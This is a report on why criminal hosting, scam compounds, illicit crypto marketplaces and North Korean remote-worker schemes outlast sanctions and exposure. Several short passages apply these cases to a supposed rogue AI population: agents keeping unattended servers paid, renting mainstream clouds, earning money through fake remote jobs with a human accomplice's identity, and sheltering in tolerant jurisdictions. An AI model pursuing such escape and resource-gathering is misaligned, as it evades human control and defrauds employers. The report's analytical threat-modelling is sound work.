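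For this reason, Zach Edwards of the security company Silent Push expected Media Land's servers to stay online until the networks that carried its traffic cut it off. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers* reports that he named two of these networks, Russia's JSC RetnNet and Britain's RETN Limited. ZeroFox's *UK Sanctions Prominent Bulletproof Hosting Provider* (2025) also predicted that the sanctions would have little effect on criminals, and called legal action in Russia to close the company highly unlikely.

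A British company generally needs a licence to take money from a firm under British sanctions, so RETN Limited had a strong reason to drop Media Land. Media Land's other carrier was Russian and did not need a licence. If RETN dropped Media Land, the company could still send its traffic through Russia, unless the foreign networks at the other end refused to accept it.

The sanctions do not seem to have crippled Volosovik's business. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) treats his service as fully operational in April 2026, five months after they were imposed, with 2,240 customer domains under observation. Those customers used a fast-flux service, which keeps changing the machine that a domain name points to. Those machines only relay traffic to a hidden server. Volosovik rented his relays from 19 hosting companies, so disconnecting Media Land's own network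 would not have removed them. It would have cut off the hidden servers only if they were on that network, and he could have moved them elsewhere.

Sanctions had not stopped Volosovik's fast-flux service, but a Russian court case did. In late April a customer complained on the Exploit forum that the service had been down for days, and the forum banned Volosovik. Intel 471 then found a court record, dated 30 April, of an appeal against his house arrest in Moscow. The case shows that his safety in Russia was conditional, but it concerned illegal payment instruments and financial fraud, so it is not evidence that Russia had begun to act against bulletproof hosting itself.

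Much of his infrastructure kept running after he disappeared. In June, 1,439 of the 2,240 domains were still active, and 1,156 of those still ran on machines that Intel 471 had linked to him. The company describes this as about 80% of the active domains, but it is only 52% of the original list, which makes the disruption look considerably larger. But some of the missing domains would have gone anyway, because phishing sites and similar pages are often short-lived.

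Intel 471 suggests that someone else may be maintaining the service, or that customers are still using what Volosovik set up before his arrest. If the second explanation is right, a criminal hosting service can run for weeks with nobody in charge. That is a modest precedent for a rogue AI population, which would have nobody in charge from the start. Unattended servers go offline once the rent runs out, but AI agents with access to money could keep paying it.

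In July 2026, the European Union also added Volosovik, Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud to its sanctions list. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), this was the first time that the EU and Britain had adopted cyber sanctions simultaneously. The same month, American prosecutors unsealed a 2024 indictment of Volosovik and two colleagues. Richland Source's *Russian natives indicted in Ohio court for international cybercrimes* (2026) reports losses of $62 million and victims in 21 American states. Prosecutors often keep such charges secret in the hope that a suspect will travel to a country that would arrest him, but if that was the plan here, it had not worked after two years.

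By August 2026, Volosovik's public business had collapsed and some of his customers had left. Intel 471's count shows that much of his criminal service was still running in June, but not whether Media Land's own network was still online.

### Aeza

The Russian authorities also arrested several managers and employees of Aeza, another St Petersburg hosting company, in the spring of 2025. Those arrested included the co-founders, Arseny Penzev and Yuri Bozoyan. The charges concerned BlackSprut, a large online drug market that had used Aeza's servers. *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) reports Penzev's defence that BlackSprut was a reseller's customer and that Aeza ended the reseller's contract after complaints.

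Aeza kept operating without them. On 1 July 2025 the United States sanctioned the company for hosting ransomware and password-stealing programs, among other things. Within a day, some of the IP addresses linked to Aeza were registered to a Serbian company, Smart Digital Ideas. A few days later, one of the address ranges passed to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. Antipov (2026) attributes these findings, in *Немецкий политик оказался владельцем сербской фирмы, помогавшей Aeza Group обходить санкции*, to Recorded Future's analysts, who were highly confident that Aeza was trying to keep control of addresses it might otherwise lose.

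The Serbian company's sole owner is a German citizen who later became a town councillor. His case shows that the owner named in a company register can be far removed from the people who run the servers. Antipov points out that owning the company does not prove that he ran any criminal infrastructure or knew what the addresses were for.

Trend Micro's *Inside the Bulletproof Hosting Business* describes the same technique in general terms. A host under pressure sets up new shell companies, and an upstream provider moves the host's address ranges to them. The servers and customers can stay where they are. Anyone who enforces sanctions by checking names against a list will miss the new company until a government adds it.

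Aeza made its first move in about a day, but the American and British governments took about four and a half months to respond. In November 2025 they sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza, along with Aeza's new director, Maksim Makarov. The American sanctions also covered Smart Digital Ideas and a company in Uzbekistan.

The European Union could have made such moves harder, but Aeza was not on its sanctions list when Vejnbender reported on the company in December 2025. RIPE NCC is a Dutch organisation, so it has to apply European sanctions. It has done so by freezing the registrations of listed companies, which keep their addresses but can't transfer them. The Swedish non-profit Qurium also names aurologic, a German company, as a supplier of Aeza's connectivity. A European listing of Aeza would have obliged aurologic to stop serving it.

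When the EU sanctioned Media Land in July 2026, it left Aeza out again. InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026) lists the four organisations in that round as Media Land, ML.Cloud, the hacker group Z-Pentest and a company called Impuls. The European Commission had declined to tell Vejnbender's outlet whether it planned to sanction Aeza, so the reason for the omission is unclear.

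Aeza was repeatedly disrupted but not suppressed, as the first section uses those terms. Its hosting service was still operating in December 2025, five months after the first American sanctions, and Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* concludes that Aeza's supply chain survived the sanctions. It is less certain how much of the business remained by late 2026, partly because Aeza had reason to avoid using its own name.

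### Zservers and Stark Industries

The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a hosting company from the Siberian city of Barnaul, in February 2025. According to Intel 471, a forum account that the authorities attribute to Alexander Mishin, one of the sanctioned men, then announced that Zservers would take no new orders but would keep serving existing customers. In the same week, Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam. That did cut off the customers using them, because the police could enter the data centre.

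Even European sanctions can come too late, as they did with Stark Industries. Two Moldovan brothers ran the company, which was registered in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers in May 2025 for enabling Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. The press had reported the plan about twelve days earlier, and the owners had begun to move IP addresses to another company. The business soon reappeared under a new brand, run by a Dutch company. Advance notice can remove most of the benefit of a freeze on transfers, because it gives owners time to move assets before the freeze begins.

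### Does blocking whole networks harm lawful customers?

Instead of waiting for slow sanctions, other networks could refuse all traffic from a known criminal host. The main objection is that this would also hit customers who have done nothing wrong. The governments behind the November 2025 sanctions shared this concern. In guidance published the same day, the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands called for a "nuanced approach", because criminal hosts are mixed in with legitimate infrastructure and blocking them can disrupt lawful activity.

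SecurityWeek's *US and Allies Sanction Russian Bulletproof Hosting Service Providers* reports that the agencies recommended filtering by network number, which blocks a whole network, by address range or by single address. Filtering by network number is the hardest to escape because the host can't get around it by switching between its own addresses, but it affects every customer of that network. Filtering a single address leaves customers at other addresses unaffected, but a fast-flux service makes the filter useless within hours.

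The guidance also recommends keeping a curated list of malicious networks and addresses and reviewing it regularly. An outdated list would miss address ranges that a host has moved to a new company, and might block whoever took over the old ones. Internet providers should tell their customers which filters they use, so that a lawful business may be able to find out why its website is unreachable.

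The strength of the objection depends on the host. Aeza took almost anyone as a customer. When Russia slowed down YouTube in the summer of 2024, Aeza promoted virtual private networks (encrypted connections that hide which sites a person visits) so that Russians could keep watching. Cutting Aeza off would have hurt ransomware groups, but probably also some people trying to get around censorship. The objection is much weaker for a network run almost entirely for criminals.

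Criminal hosting is hardest to block when criminals rent from ordinary companies. From 2018 to 2020, one malware campaign used a Yalishanda service hidden among large cloud providers such as Alibaba and Google Cloud, according to Intel 471. After Yalishanda's arrest in 2026, customers who left his known machines most often moved to Cloudflare, a large American company that relays and protects web traffic. Cloudflare took in 84 of the domains. Intel 471 advises defenders not to block an entire hosting company merely because some criminals use it, and blocking Cloudflare would make a large part of the web unreachable.

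This move to Cloudflare fits one of the guidance's aims. The Record reports that the agencies wanted to push criminals towards legitimate providers, which respond to victims' complaints and to requests from the police. A phishing site behind Cloudflare is harder to stop by blocking a whole network, but easier to remove through a complaint. Whether the public gains depends on how quickly Cloudflare acts and how easily the criminal can open another account. A rogue AI population that rented from mainstream clouds would present the same trade-off, because no one could disconnect its hosts, but those hosts would have staff who answer complaints.

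Raising criminal hosts' costs may also hurt them, even without blocking anything. KrebsOnSecurity summarises a study of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host whose servers the Dutch authorities seized in 2018. Using the company's own records, the researchers found that it resold capacity from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, which left few points where anyone could cut off its supply. But its profits were so thin that even a small rise in costs might have made it unsustainable.

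Repeated disruption could work even when no single action takes a host offline, because a host that has to keep moving loses money and customers. This argument is weaker for expensive services. Intel 471's chief operating officer, Jason Passwaters, told the Black Hat security conference in 2017 that Yalishanda's customers were more sophisticated than most criminals and could afford his prices. They might pay more, particularly if every competing host faced the same pressure.

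## Why do large fraud operations outlast public exposure?

Aeza could move its network addresses to another company in about a day, but a scam compound is a cluster of guarded buildings that cannot move. Such compounds have operated in Cambodia and Myanmar for years, some at locations journalists had named, and their suppliers advertised in public chat groups. North Korean programmers drew salaries from American companies long after the US government had warned employers about them. Outsiders could see much of these operations, but for years they mostly removed parts that the operators could replace.

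### The Prince Group and its compounds

Workers in scam compounds defraud people abroad over the internet, often because guards will not let them leave. The industry grew quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia took over empty hotels and resorts, according to Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic. His 2026 commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, cites an estimate of 300,000 trafficked workers in the compounds.

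Their best-known fraud is "pig butchering". A worker writes to a stranger under an invented name, often pretending to have the wrong number, and spends days or months building trust. The worker then recommends investing in cryptocurrency and helps the victim use a website the scammers control. The site shows false profits, so the victim pays in more. Once the money is gone, the worker stops replying.

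The Prince Group is a Cambodian conglomerate with a bank, property companies and more than 100 businesses in over 30 countries. The US Justice Department's indictment of its founder and chairman, *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025), alleges that the group built and ran at least ten compounds. Prosecutors say Chen kept a ledger of the frauds run in each part of one compound, and that his files described two "phone farms" where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts. In 2022 an alleged accomplice boasted that the group had earned more than $30 million a day in 2018. Chen denies all the charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court*.

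Outsiders could see the buildings, though not the ledgers. One compound belonged to the Jinbei hotel and casino in the coastal city of Sihanoukville. People living near another told journalists they had seen guards bring back escaped workers who had been severely beaten. The US Treasury Department's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* reports that in 2022 the FBI broke up a money-laundering network in New York and identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million to scammers at Jinbei. In April 2023 Chen travelled to the United States on a diplomatic passport. Prosecutors did not charge him until October 2025, and it is unclear whether they had connected him to the fraud when he visited.

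Cambodian police were best placed to act, since the compounds were in their jurisdiction. The indictment alleges that Prince executives paid officials for advance warning of raids, and that one executive boasted that nothing happened to "us" during crackdowns. It also describes corrupt dealings with Chinese security officials, although China eventually took Chen into custody.

On 14 October 2025, American prosecutors unsealed the indictment, and the US Treasury sanctioned 146 people and companies in the Prince network. These included 117 affiliated businesses, the vast majority of which the Treasury describes as offshore shell companies with no apparent real business. Britain sanctioned Chen, his holding company and key associates the same day.

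On the same day, prosecutors asked a court for permanent ownership of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The US Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* calls this the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. Chen had held the private keys (the codes needed to spend the coins) himself, so prosecutors could not get the coins by ordering a bank or exchange to hand them over. The coins were nevertheless already in American custody, and the government has not explained how it obtained them.

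At $30 million a day, $15 billion would be 500 days of takings. That comparison is rough, because the daily figure is a boast and bitcoin's price has changed a great deal since 2018. Even so, few actions against cybercrime have probably cost an operator as much. The money may not have reached any victims. Dozens of parties claim the coins, among them Chen and people who say they or their relatives were victims of terrorist attacks and that the coins came from Iran. Lawyers for fraud victims want to know how and when the government got the coins, because the answer could strengthen their clients' claims, according to ICIJ's *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*.

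Cambodia stripped Chen of his citizenship in January 2026 and sent him to China, so the American prosecutors who charged him cannot reach him. China formally arrested him on 6 July, according to *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026), which cites the Chinese magazine Caixin. Chinese prosecutors dropped a count of concealing criminal proceeds but added copyright infringement and intentional injury, the second of which can carry the death penalty.

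Other countries seized Prince property, made arrests and froze assets worth billions of dollars in total, according to the US Treasury Department's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* (June 2026). Some compounds in Cambodia closed, and more than 1,400 Indonesians asked their embassy for help leaving the country. It is unclear from the American announcements how many of the ten Prince compounds closed.

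Parts of the network were still coming to light eight months after the first sanctions. In June the Treasury added 35 more targets. One was Hu Xiaowei, who has been described as Chen's second-in-command. The October list had included him under an alias, Chen Xiao'er, so a bank that searched the list for "Hu Xiaowei" could have missed him. One of Hu's subordinates controlled 11 companies in Britain and one in Hong Kong.

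The Prince Group thus suffered severe disruption, as defined in the first section, about three years after the FBI traced victims' money to one of its compounds. Other groups remained. In April 2026 the Treasury sanctioned Kok An, a Cambodian senator, and what it called his criminal network.

### Myanmar and beyond

Many of Myanmar's scam compounds are near the Thai border, in areas where armed groups hold more power than the national police. Thailand supplied some of these areas with electricity and internet access, which gave it unusual power over them. In February 2025, it cut off both, along with fuel. Compounds switched to generators and satellite internet, but the pressure also helped free thousands of workers.

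The US Treasury sanctioned Saw Chit Thu, a Burmese warlord, in May 2025. American agents have since joined Thai police in Bangkok to investigate Tai Chang and other compounds across the border in Myanmar, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Announces Seizure*. They can trace money and identify leaders from there, but they cannot raid the compounds.

The Strike Force, which several American agencies set up in November 2025, has therefore targeted the resources the compounds use. In 2026 it seized 503 scam websites and froze $700 million in cryptocurrency, according to the US Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*. The websites are probably the smaller loss for the scammers, since they can copy a fake investment site to a new domain more easily than they can replace money taken from victims.

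Fraud operations can also open in new countries. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that an American team and local police took down 13 centres run by Chinese crime syndicates in Madagascar. These centres may have been branches of Southeast Asian groups or competitors that developed separately, so they do not prove that operations moved there from Cambodia.

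### Huione Guarantee and its successors

Scammers buy much of what they need, including personal data about possible victims, fake investment websites and money laundering. From 2021 the largest marketplace for these was Huione Guarantee, a network of Chinese-language chat groups on the messaging app Telegram. Merchants paid a deposit to the marketplace, which could use it to compensate customers who did not get what they had paid for. Some merchants on such marketplaces sold electrified shackles, which scam compounds use to restrain workers.

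Customers paid in USDT, a digital token that Tether issues and keeps at a value of about one US dollar. USDT moves on public blockchains, mostly TRON, so analysts can add up a marketplace's transactions once they know its addresses. In July 2024, Elliptic published its first investigation of Huione Guarantee and put the total at at least $11 billion. The marketplace's owner was also publicly known to be Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with close links to the country's ruling family.

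Telegram could have closed the chat groups and Tether could have frozen the tokens, but Huione Guarantee stayed open for another ten months. On 5 May 2025, FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime, published a proposal to cut Huione Group off from American banks (*Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution*, 2025). On 13 May, Telegram banned thousands of Huione's channels and usernames, and the marketplace announced that it was closing.

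FinCEN finalized its rule that October. It found that Huione Group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including $37 million from North Korean thefts, $36 million from investment scams and $300 million from other online scams. These sums make up less than a tenth of the total, so the published breakdown doesn't show where most of the money came from. The rule blocked Huione's access to American banks, including through other foreign banks, but its reach was limited because USDT passes directly from one user to another.

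Huione encouraged its merchants to move to a rival called Tudou Guarantee. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that Huione owned 30% of Tudou. Tudou's merchants received and stored their money through Huione Pay, the group's payment company. *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*, by TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, reports that Huione Pay's volume therefore rose by 50% after the ban and then settled at about 10% above its earlier level. If TRM Labs is right, the ban closed the world's largest illicit marketplace without at first reducing its owner's payment business.

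Huione's business later collapsed. Its volumes had fallen by nearly 100% by September 2026, and Tudou's had fallen by about 74% before it shut down, according to TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026). Robinson attributes Tudou's closure to pressure from Chinese police after the fall of the Prince Group. In April 2026 Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, was extradited to China, where the authorities describe Huione as a Prince subsidiary.

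The table gives Elliptic's estimates for Huione and Tudou, and the US Treasury's minimum for Xinbi, the marketplace that gained most from their decline.

| Marketplace | Transactions | Main disruption | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | At least $31 billion from 2021 | Telegram's ban in May 2025 | Merchants moved to Tudou |
| Tudou Guarantee | $14.6 billion from 2023 | Pressure from Chinese police, closed in early 2026 | Xinbi took the lead |
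| Xinbi Guarantee | Over $24 billion from about 2022 | American sanctions and seizures in September 2026 | Xinbi announced a switch to another token |

TRM Labs puts Xinbi's total much higher, at more than $36 billion, but counts only $17 billion in inflows. The larger figure may include outflows as well, which would explain most of the difference.

Telegram had banned Xinbi at the same time as Huione, but Xinbi opened new channels, and its daily inflows nearly doubled between May and December 2025. When asked why it had not closed the new channels, Telegram said it no longer prohibited such marketplaces, because they gave Chinese users a way around their government's limits on moving money abroad. RUSI's commentary describes Xinbi as almost entirely devoted to scams. Some customers may well have used it to get around those limits, but Telegram could have kept the channels open for them and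 still removed merchants who sold stolen data.

Xinbi was handling $35 million a day when Robinson wrote in 2026. At that rate it would handle nearly $13 billion a year, more than Huione's annual average over its lifetime. But Huione was probably much busier at its end than at its beginning, so the comparison does not show that the market had fully recovered.

On 9 September 2026 the United States moved against several parts of Xinbi at once. A court had authorised the seizure of its Telegram channels, which more than 4,600 vendors were using. With Tether's help, investigators also took $52.8 million from 52 digital wallets, about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover. The Treasury sanctioned Xinbi and two software companies whose products would have helped it survive. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*, Xinbi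 had begun moving merchants to an encrypted messaging app called SafeW around June 2025, when it also launched its own wallet. So it had spent more than a year preparing for the loss of Telegram.

Xinbi responded to Tether's freeze by announcing a switch to USDD, a token that is harder to seize. Robinson told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch, but that the sanctions would make this very difficult.

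The US also kept acting against Huione long after its marketplace closed. In June 2026, 13 months after the Telegram ban, investigators seized a cloud computing account that had run part of Huione's systems, according to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*. On the same day, FinCEN proposed extending its rule to H-Pay Service, a company it regards as part of Huione, and to any successor. If the rule didn't cover successors, Huione could escape it each time it set up a new company, much as Aeza did with its addresses.

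### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing programmers in remote jobs under false identities. Many of these programmers live in China or Russia. A worker applies with a stolen or borrowed American identity, and the employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there keeps the laptop switched on and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet connection. A home with many of these laptops is called a laptop farm. Most of the salary goes to the North Korean government.

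The US State Department, Treasury and FBI jointly warned employers about this scheme in May 2022. They described thousands of workers, some earning more than $300,000 a year, and listed warning signs companies could check. Employers could see a worker's application, laptop connection and payroll account, while job platforms and banks could see other parts of the scheme. American police could act against accomplices in the United States, but they had little chance of arresting the workers and even less of arresting the officials who employed them.

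The prosecutions show that one accomplice could support fraud on a large scale. Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, where FBI agents found more than 90 laptops in October 2023. The workers she helped used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million over three years. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

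In December 2024 prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme they said had earned at least $88 million in about six years. In June 2025 they announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. By November 2025 five more people had pleaded guilty to helping North Korea, most for their roles in schemes that affected 136 American companies.

These cases account for a small part of the income. In 2024 a United Nations panel of experts reported an estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year for the whole programme. Chapman's network brought in less than $6 million a year, a little over 2% of the lower figure. The estimate has a wide range because the workers' salaries are mixed in with ordinary payrolls and nobody outside North Korea has a full list of the workers.

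The searches and prison sentences had not stopped recruitment by the end of 2025. That December, Amazon's chief security officer wrote that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that the number it detected had grown 27% from one quarter to the next. Better detection could explain part of that growth, and the blocked applicants earned nothing from Amazon. The figures end in 2025, so they don't show how large the scheme was in 2026.

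A rogue AI population could pay for its computing power in a similar way. AI agents can already do much of a remote programmer's work, and a human accomplice could lend them an identity and a bank account. A suspicious employer would probably close one account and dismiss one "employee" without learning what else the same agents were doing.

### Why account checks did not end the operations

Banks and employers usually ask new customers and employees to prove their identity. These checks catch invented people fairly well, but these operations often used real ones. Chapman's address and the stolen identities were genuine. Scammers also move money through mule accounts, which are bank accounts whose holders let someone else use them, so a bank that checks the holder's passport will find nothing wrong with it.

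A payment check may fail because victims send the money themselves. In a network that prosecutors found in Brooklyn, someone posing as an account manager told victims which bank accounts to wire their investments to. The victim's bank saw a customer making a transfer with the correct password. The weeks of friendly messages that would have explained the transfer were on a messaging app, whose operator did not see the payment.

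Once the money is converted to cryptocurrency, it may not pass through another identity check for a long time, because anyone can create a wallet without giving a name. Prince associates are accused of splitting large sums across scores of addresses and then recombining them in a few. Blockchain analysts can often trace these transfers, but tracing doesn't stop the next payment unless someone can freeze the tokens.

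Operators also prepared to lose accounts. Prince's files included instructions for registering social media accounts in bulk, and in 2018 an executive helped to buy millions of phone numbers and account passwords. Two phone farms had 76,000 accounts between them, so a platform could close thousands without shutting down either farm. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) reports that during a "Disruption Week", companies interrupted millions of social media, email and internet accounts that scammers were using. This may have protected many people from fraud, but the number of interrupted accounts does not show how many the scammers replaced.

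The marketplaces made replacement easier by selling accounts and identity documents. Their merchants have adapted too. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) describes a vendor that advertised on both Xinbi and another marketplace, Dabai, so losing one would not have cut it off from customers. Merchants also increasingly buy anonymous phone numbers and link several usernames to one Telegram account.

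Most companies also have little reason to pursue an operation beyond their own service. An employer that dismisses a false worker has solved its own problem, but the worker can apply elsewhere the next day. If the employer shared the laptop's delivery address and the payroll details, other companies could look for the same accomplice. But sharing them takes time and may embarrass the employer or expose it to a lawsuit.

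Checks still made fraud more expensive. Much of the demand for marketplaces such as Huione came from scammers who had to pay someone else to get their money past a bank. Checks also left records that investigators could use later, as the FBI did when it traced the 259 victims' losses to Jinbei. But the most damaging actions hit things that many accounts depended on, such as Chen's bitcoin, the marketplaces' channels and the wallets in which Xinbi collected its vendors' payments.

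## Why is a known operation not stopped?

American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi about three years after the FBI traced victims' money to one of the Prince Group's compounds. Telegram left Huione's channels open for ten months after Elliptic exposed them. Delays like these happen because defenders cannot act, choose not to, or choose to wait. Each reason needs a different remedy. Hiring more investigators would not help with a suspect whom no police force can reach, nor would a new treaty help a force with no detectives to spare. The reason also depends on the defender. For example, the FBI cannot reach a ransomware developer in Moscow, but the Moscow police could arrest him.

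### Police who cannot reach the operators

When the FBI or Britain's National Crime Agency identifies a suspect abroad, its officers have no power to make an arrest there. They have to ask the other country for help, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which countries agree to collect evidence for each other. For *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, Wilde and Landi (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, lawyers and security specialists. They report that even with such a treaty, an arrest or extradition can take months or years and may never happen.

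The evidence for a single attack may also be spread across several countries. Criminals might rent a server in one country, relay their traffic through hijacked machines in several others, and attack a victim somewhere else. Police can generally compel only companies in their own country to hand over records, so an investigator tracing the attack may need a new request at every step. If the criminals move as fast as Aeza did, investigators can lose track of them before the first reply arrives.

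No court or police force has authority over all the parts of such an operation. Limited jurisdiction used to be a problem even within the United States. In 2015 the FBI seized a server in North Carolina that hosted a website for child sexual abuse material. The agency secretly ran the site for two weeks and put malware on the devices of more than 1,300 visitors to identify them. Some defendants later successfully contested their charges because the judge's warrant was valid only in one court district. Since a rule change in late 2016, a single warrant can cover any number of devices if the criminals have hidden their location or the victims are in five or more districts. The FBI has used the new rule against several botnets, although Wilde and Landi report that some legal scholars doubt it would survive a court challenge without a law to support it.

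The rule change made action possible even though detection had not improved. But it cannot give an American judge authority over a server in St Petersburg. Private companies sometimes have more freedom than police, since an upstream provider can disconnect a criminal host without a warrant, but they can't arrest anyone.

Safe havens protect the people running an operation better than they protect its machines. Police seized LockBit's servers while its alleged administrator was in Russia. The FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy says that "permissive jurisdictions" often put offenders beyond the bureau's immediate reach, so it also counts seizures of money, servers and tools as successes.

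Other operations lasted for years with essential parts inside the United States. McColo's servers and Christina Chapman's laptop farm were both there, and the ransomware group Hive stored critical data on two servers in Los Angeles. A foreign safe haven cannot fully explain why these operations lasted.

### How Russia treats its cybercriminals

Russia is the best-known safe haven for ransomware groups. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (September 2021), the first of three reports on these groups' relationship with the Russian state, distinguishes direct associations, indirect affiliations and tacit agreements. A criminal who carries out tasks for an intelligence service has a direct association. Under a tacit agreement, nobody gives orders, but the authorities leave criminals alone as long as their work suits the state or at least does not harm it.

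Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0* (January 2023) applied the same scheme to the war in Ukraine, during which some groups openly pledged allegiance to the Kremlin. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) argues that Russia has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. In this account, the authorities arrest people who have become an embarrassment and protect those who are useful.

The case of Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the best evidence that Russia can act when it wants to. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the servers of Cryptex and two related services, which the US government accuses of laundering more than a billion dollars. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own case and claimed to have arrested nearly 100 people and seized $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future doubts that investigators could have prepared such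 large raids in a week, and concludes that they had probably been watching Cryptex for some time. If so, Russian officials already knew about the operation and acted only when foreign pressure made inaction harmful to them.

The authorities have treated leading members of Conti differently. German police identify Vitalii Kovalev as the group's leader, known as "Stern", and he was added to the EU's most-wanted list in May 2025. As of October 2025, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him. In leaked chats, another criminal claimed that Kovalev had links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. A Conti member called "Professor" wrote that his "paying" contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted information about COVID-19. It's unclear whether "Professor" was an informant or was bribing them for protection.

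Criminals' boasts in leaked chats are weak evidence, and the theory is hard to refute because anyone Russia arrests can be called expendable and anyone it leaves alone can be called useful. Recorded Future acknowledges other possible explanations, including bribery and rivalry between agencies. Some Conti members believed that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware while the ordinary police sided with the Americans. Russian media also reported the arrest of a member of Conti's circle, Fyodor Andreev, two months after German police put him on their wanted list.

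But Recorded Future also made a testable prediction. In October 2025 it expected Russia to act against money launderers and some hosting companies over the next six to twelve months, while avoiding decisive action against the most valuable operators. The house arrest of Media Land's owner, Aleksandr Volosovik, in spring 2026 fits this prediction, though one case is modest support.

Criminals seem to understand that their safety depends on whom they attack. Ransomware groups have long forbidden attacks on Russia and its neighbours. Since 2024, Recorded Future has seen them also exclude the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. Russian courts have also been lenient. Recorded Future cites press reports that members of the REvil ransomware group received suspended sentences.

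Protection can end when the host government changes its mind, as Cambodia did when it handed Chen Zhi to China. The United States is trying to get other governments to end such protection. According to Kennedys' *Will the executive branch’s new cyber strategy be a watershed moment*, a 2026 executive order directs the secretary of state to demand that foreign governments act against transnational criminal groups and to impose consequences on countries that tolerate them.

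A government could also shelter a rogue AI population by refusing to shut down the servers hosting it, particularly if the agents did no harm in that country.

### Too few investigators, and other priorities

Police can reach many criminals and still not pursue them. In 2018 the American think tank Third Way estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* that fewer than 1% of malicious cyber incidents in the United States led to any enforcement action against the attackers. Third Way's *A Roadmap to Strengthen US Cyber Enforcement* put arrests at three for every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI. These figures are old, and they count incidents rather than criminals. LockBit had far more victims than affiliates, so a few dozen arrests could catch the people behind a large share of attacks. But many victims never report an attack, so the share of all incidents that lead to an arrest is probably even lower.

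Newer figures from England and Wales concern fraud, much of it online. The Police Foundation's *A ‘victimless crime’?* reports that fraud had 4.1 million victims in 2024 and made up 43% of crime against people aged over 16. Victims report less than a third of frauds to the police, who consider 3.5% of the reported cases suitable for investigation, or at most about 1.2% of all frauds. By comparison, 13% of offences involving a knife led to a charge or summons in the year covered by the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026*. That is nearly four times the share of reported frauds considered suitable even for investigation. Police Professional's *New report calls for overhaul of fraud policing* says 3,641 fraud cases resulted in a charge in the latest year for which it gives figures, 10% fewer than the year before.

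Fraud also spreads its losses over many people. The British government estimates that fraud costs £6.8 billion a year, or roughly £1,700 per victim. A detective would struggle to justify an international investigation over £1,700, even if the same gang had taken that much from each of thousands of people. Most cases go to one of 43 local police forces, so each force may see only a few of a gang's victims. In the FBI's investigation of the Jinbei compound, the combined losses of 259 victims made a much stronger case than any one victim's loss.

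The shortage of investigators is partly a political choice. National Technology News' *Police Foundation calls for revamp of UK fraud strategy* quotes a British member of parliament as saying that fraud, economic crime and cybercrime make up half of all crime but get less than 1% of police resources. In a 2025 survey by The Police Foundation, 88% of police workers disagreed that officers had enough resources. An individual officer may have no time to investigate, but ministers and police chiefs could hire more investigators or move officers from other work.

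In 2025 the US government moved many FBI staff to immigration work. The Intercept's *FBI Redirected a Quarter of Staff to Target Immigrants* (2026) reports that 9,161 of the bureau's 38,000 employees worked on immigration at some point between President Trump's inauguration and early September 2025, compared with 279 assigned to it before then. The total includes people who spent only part of their time on immigration, so it overstates the loss to other investigations. The Daily Herald reports that some agents came from cybercrime duties, but it is unclear how many. The FBI also continued to take part in large operations, including the one against Gootloader. Political priorities can therefore change an agency's capacity quickly, though these reports don't show how many cybercrime cases the FBI dropped.

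Military hackers could do some of this work, and Wilde and Landi think armed forces and intelligence services are often the best equipped for it. But crime for profit may rank below their other priorities. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, reportedly disrupted a botnet that criminals used for ransomware and other purposes, but it did so as the 2020 presidential election approached. Wilde and Landi still prefer to leave most such operations to police, arguing that regular military attacks on criminals abroad could encourage more aggression between states than they prevent.

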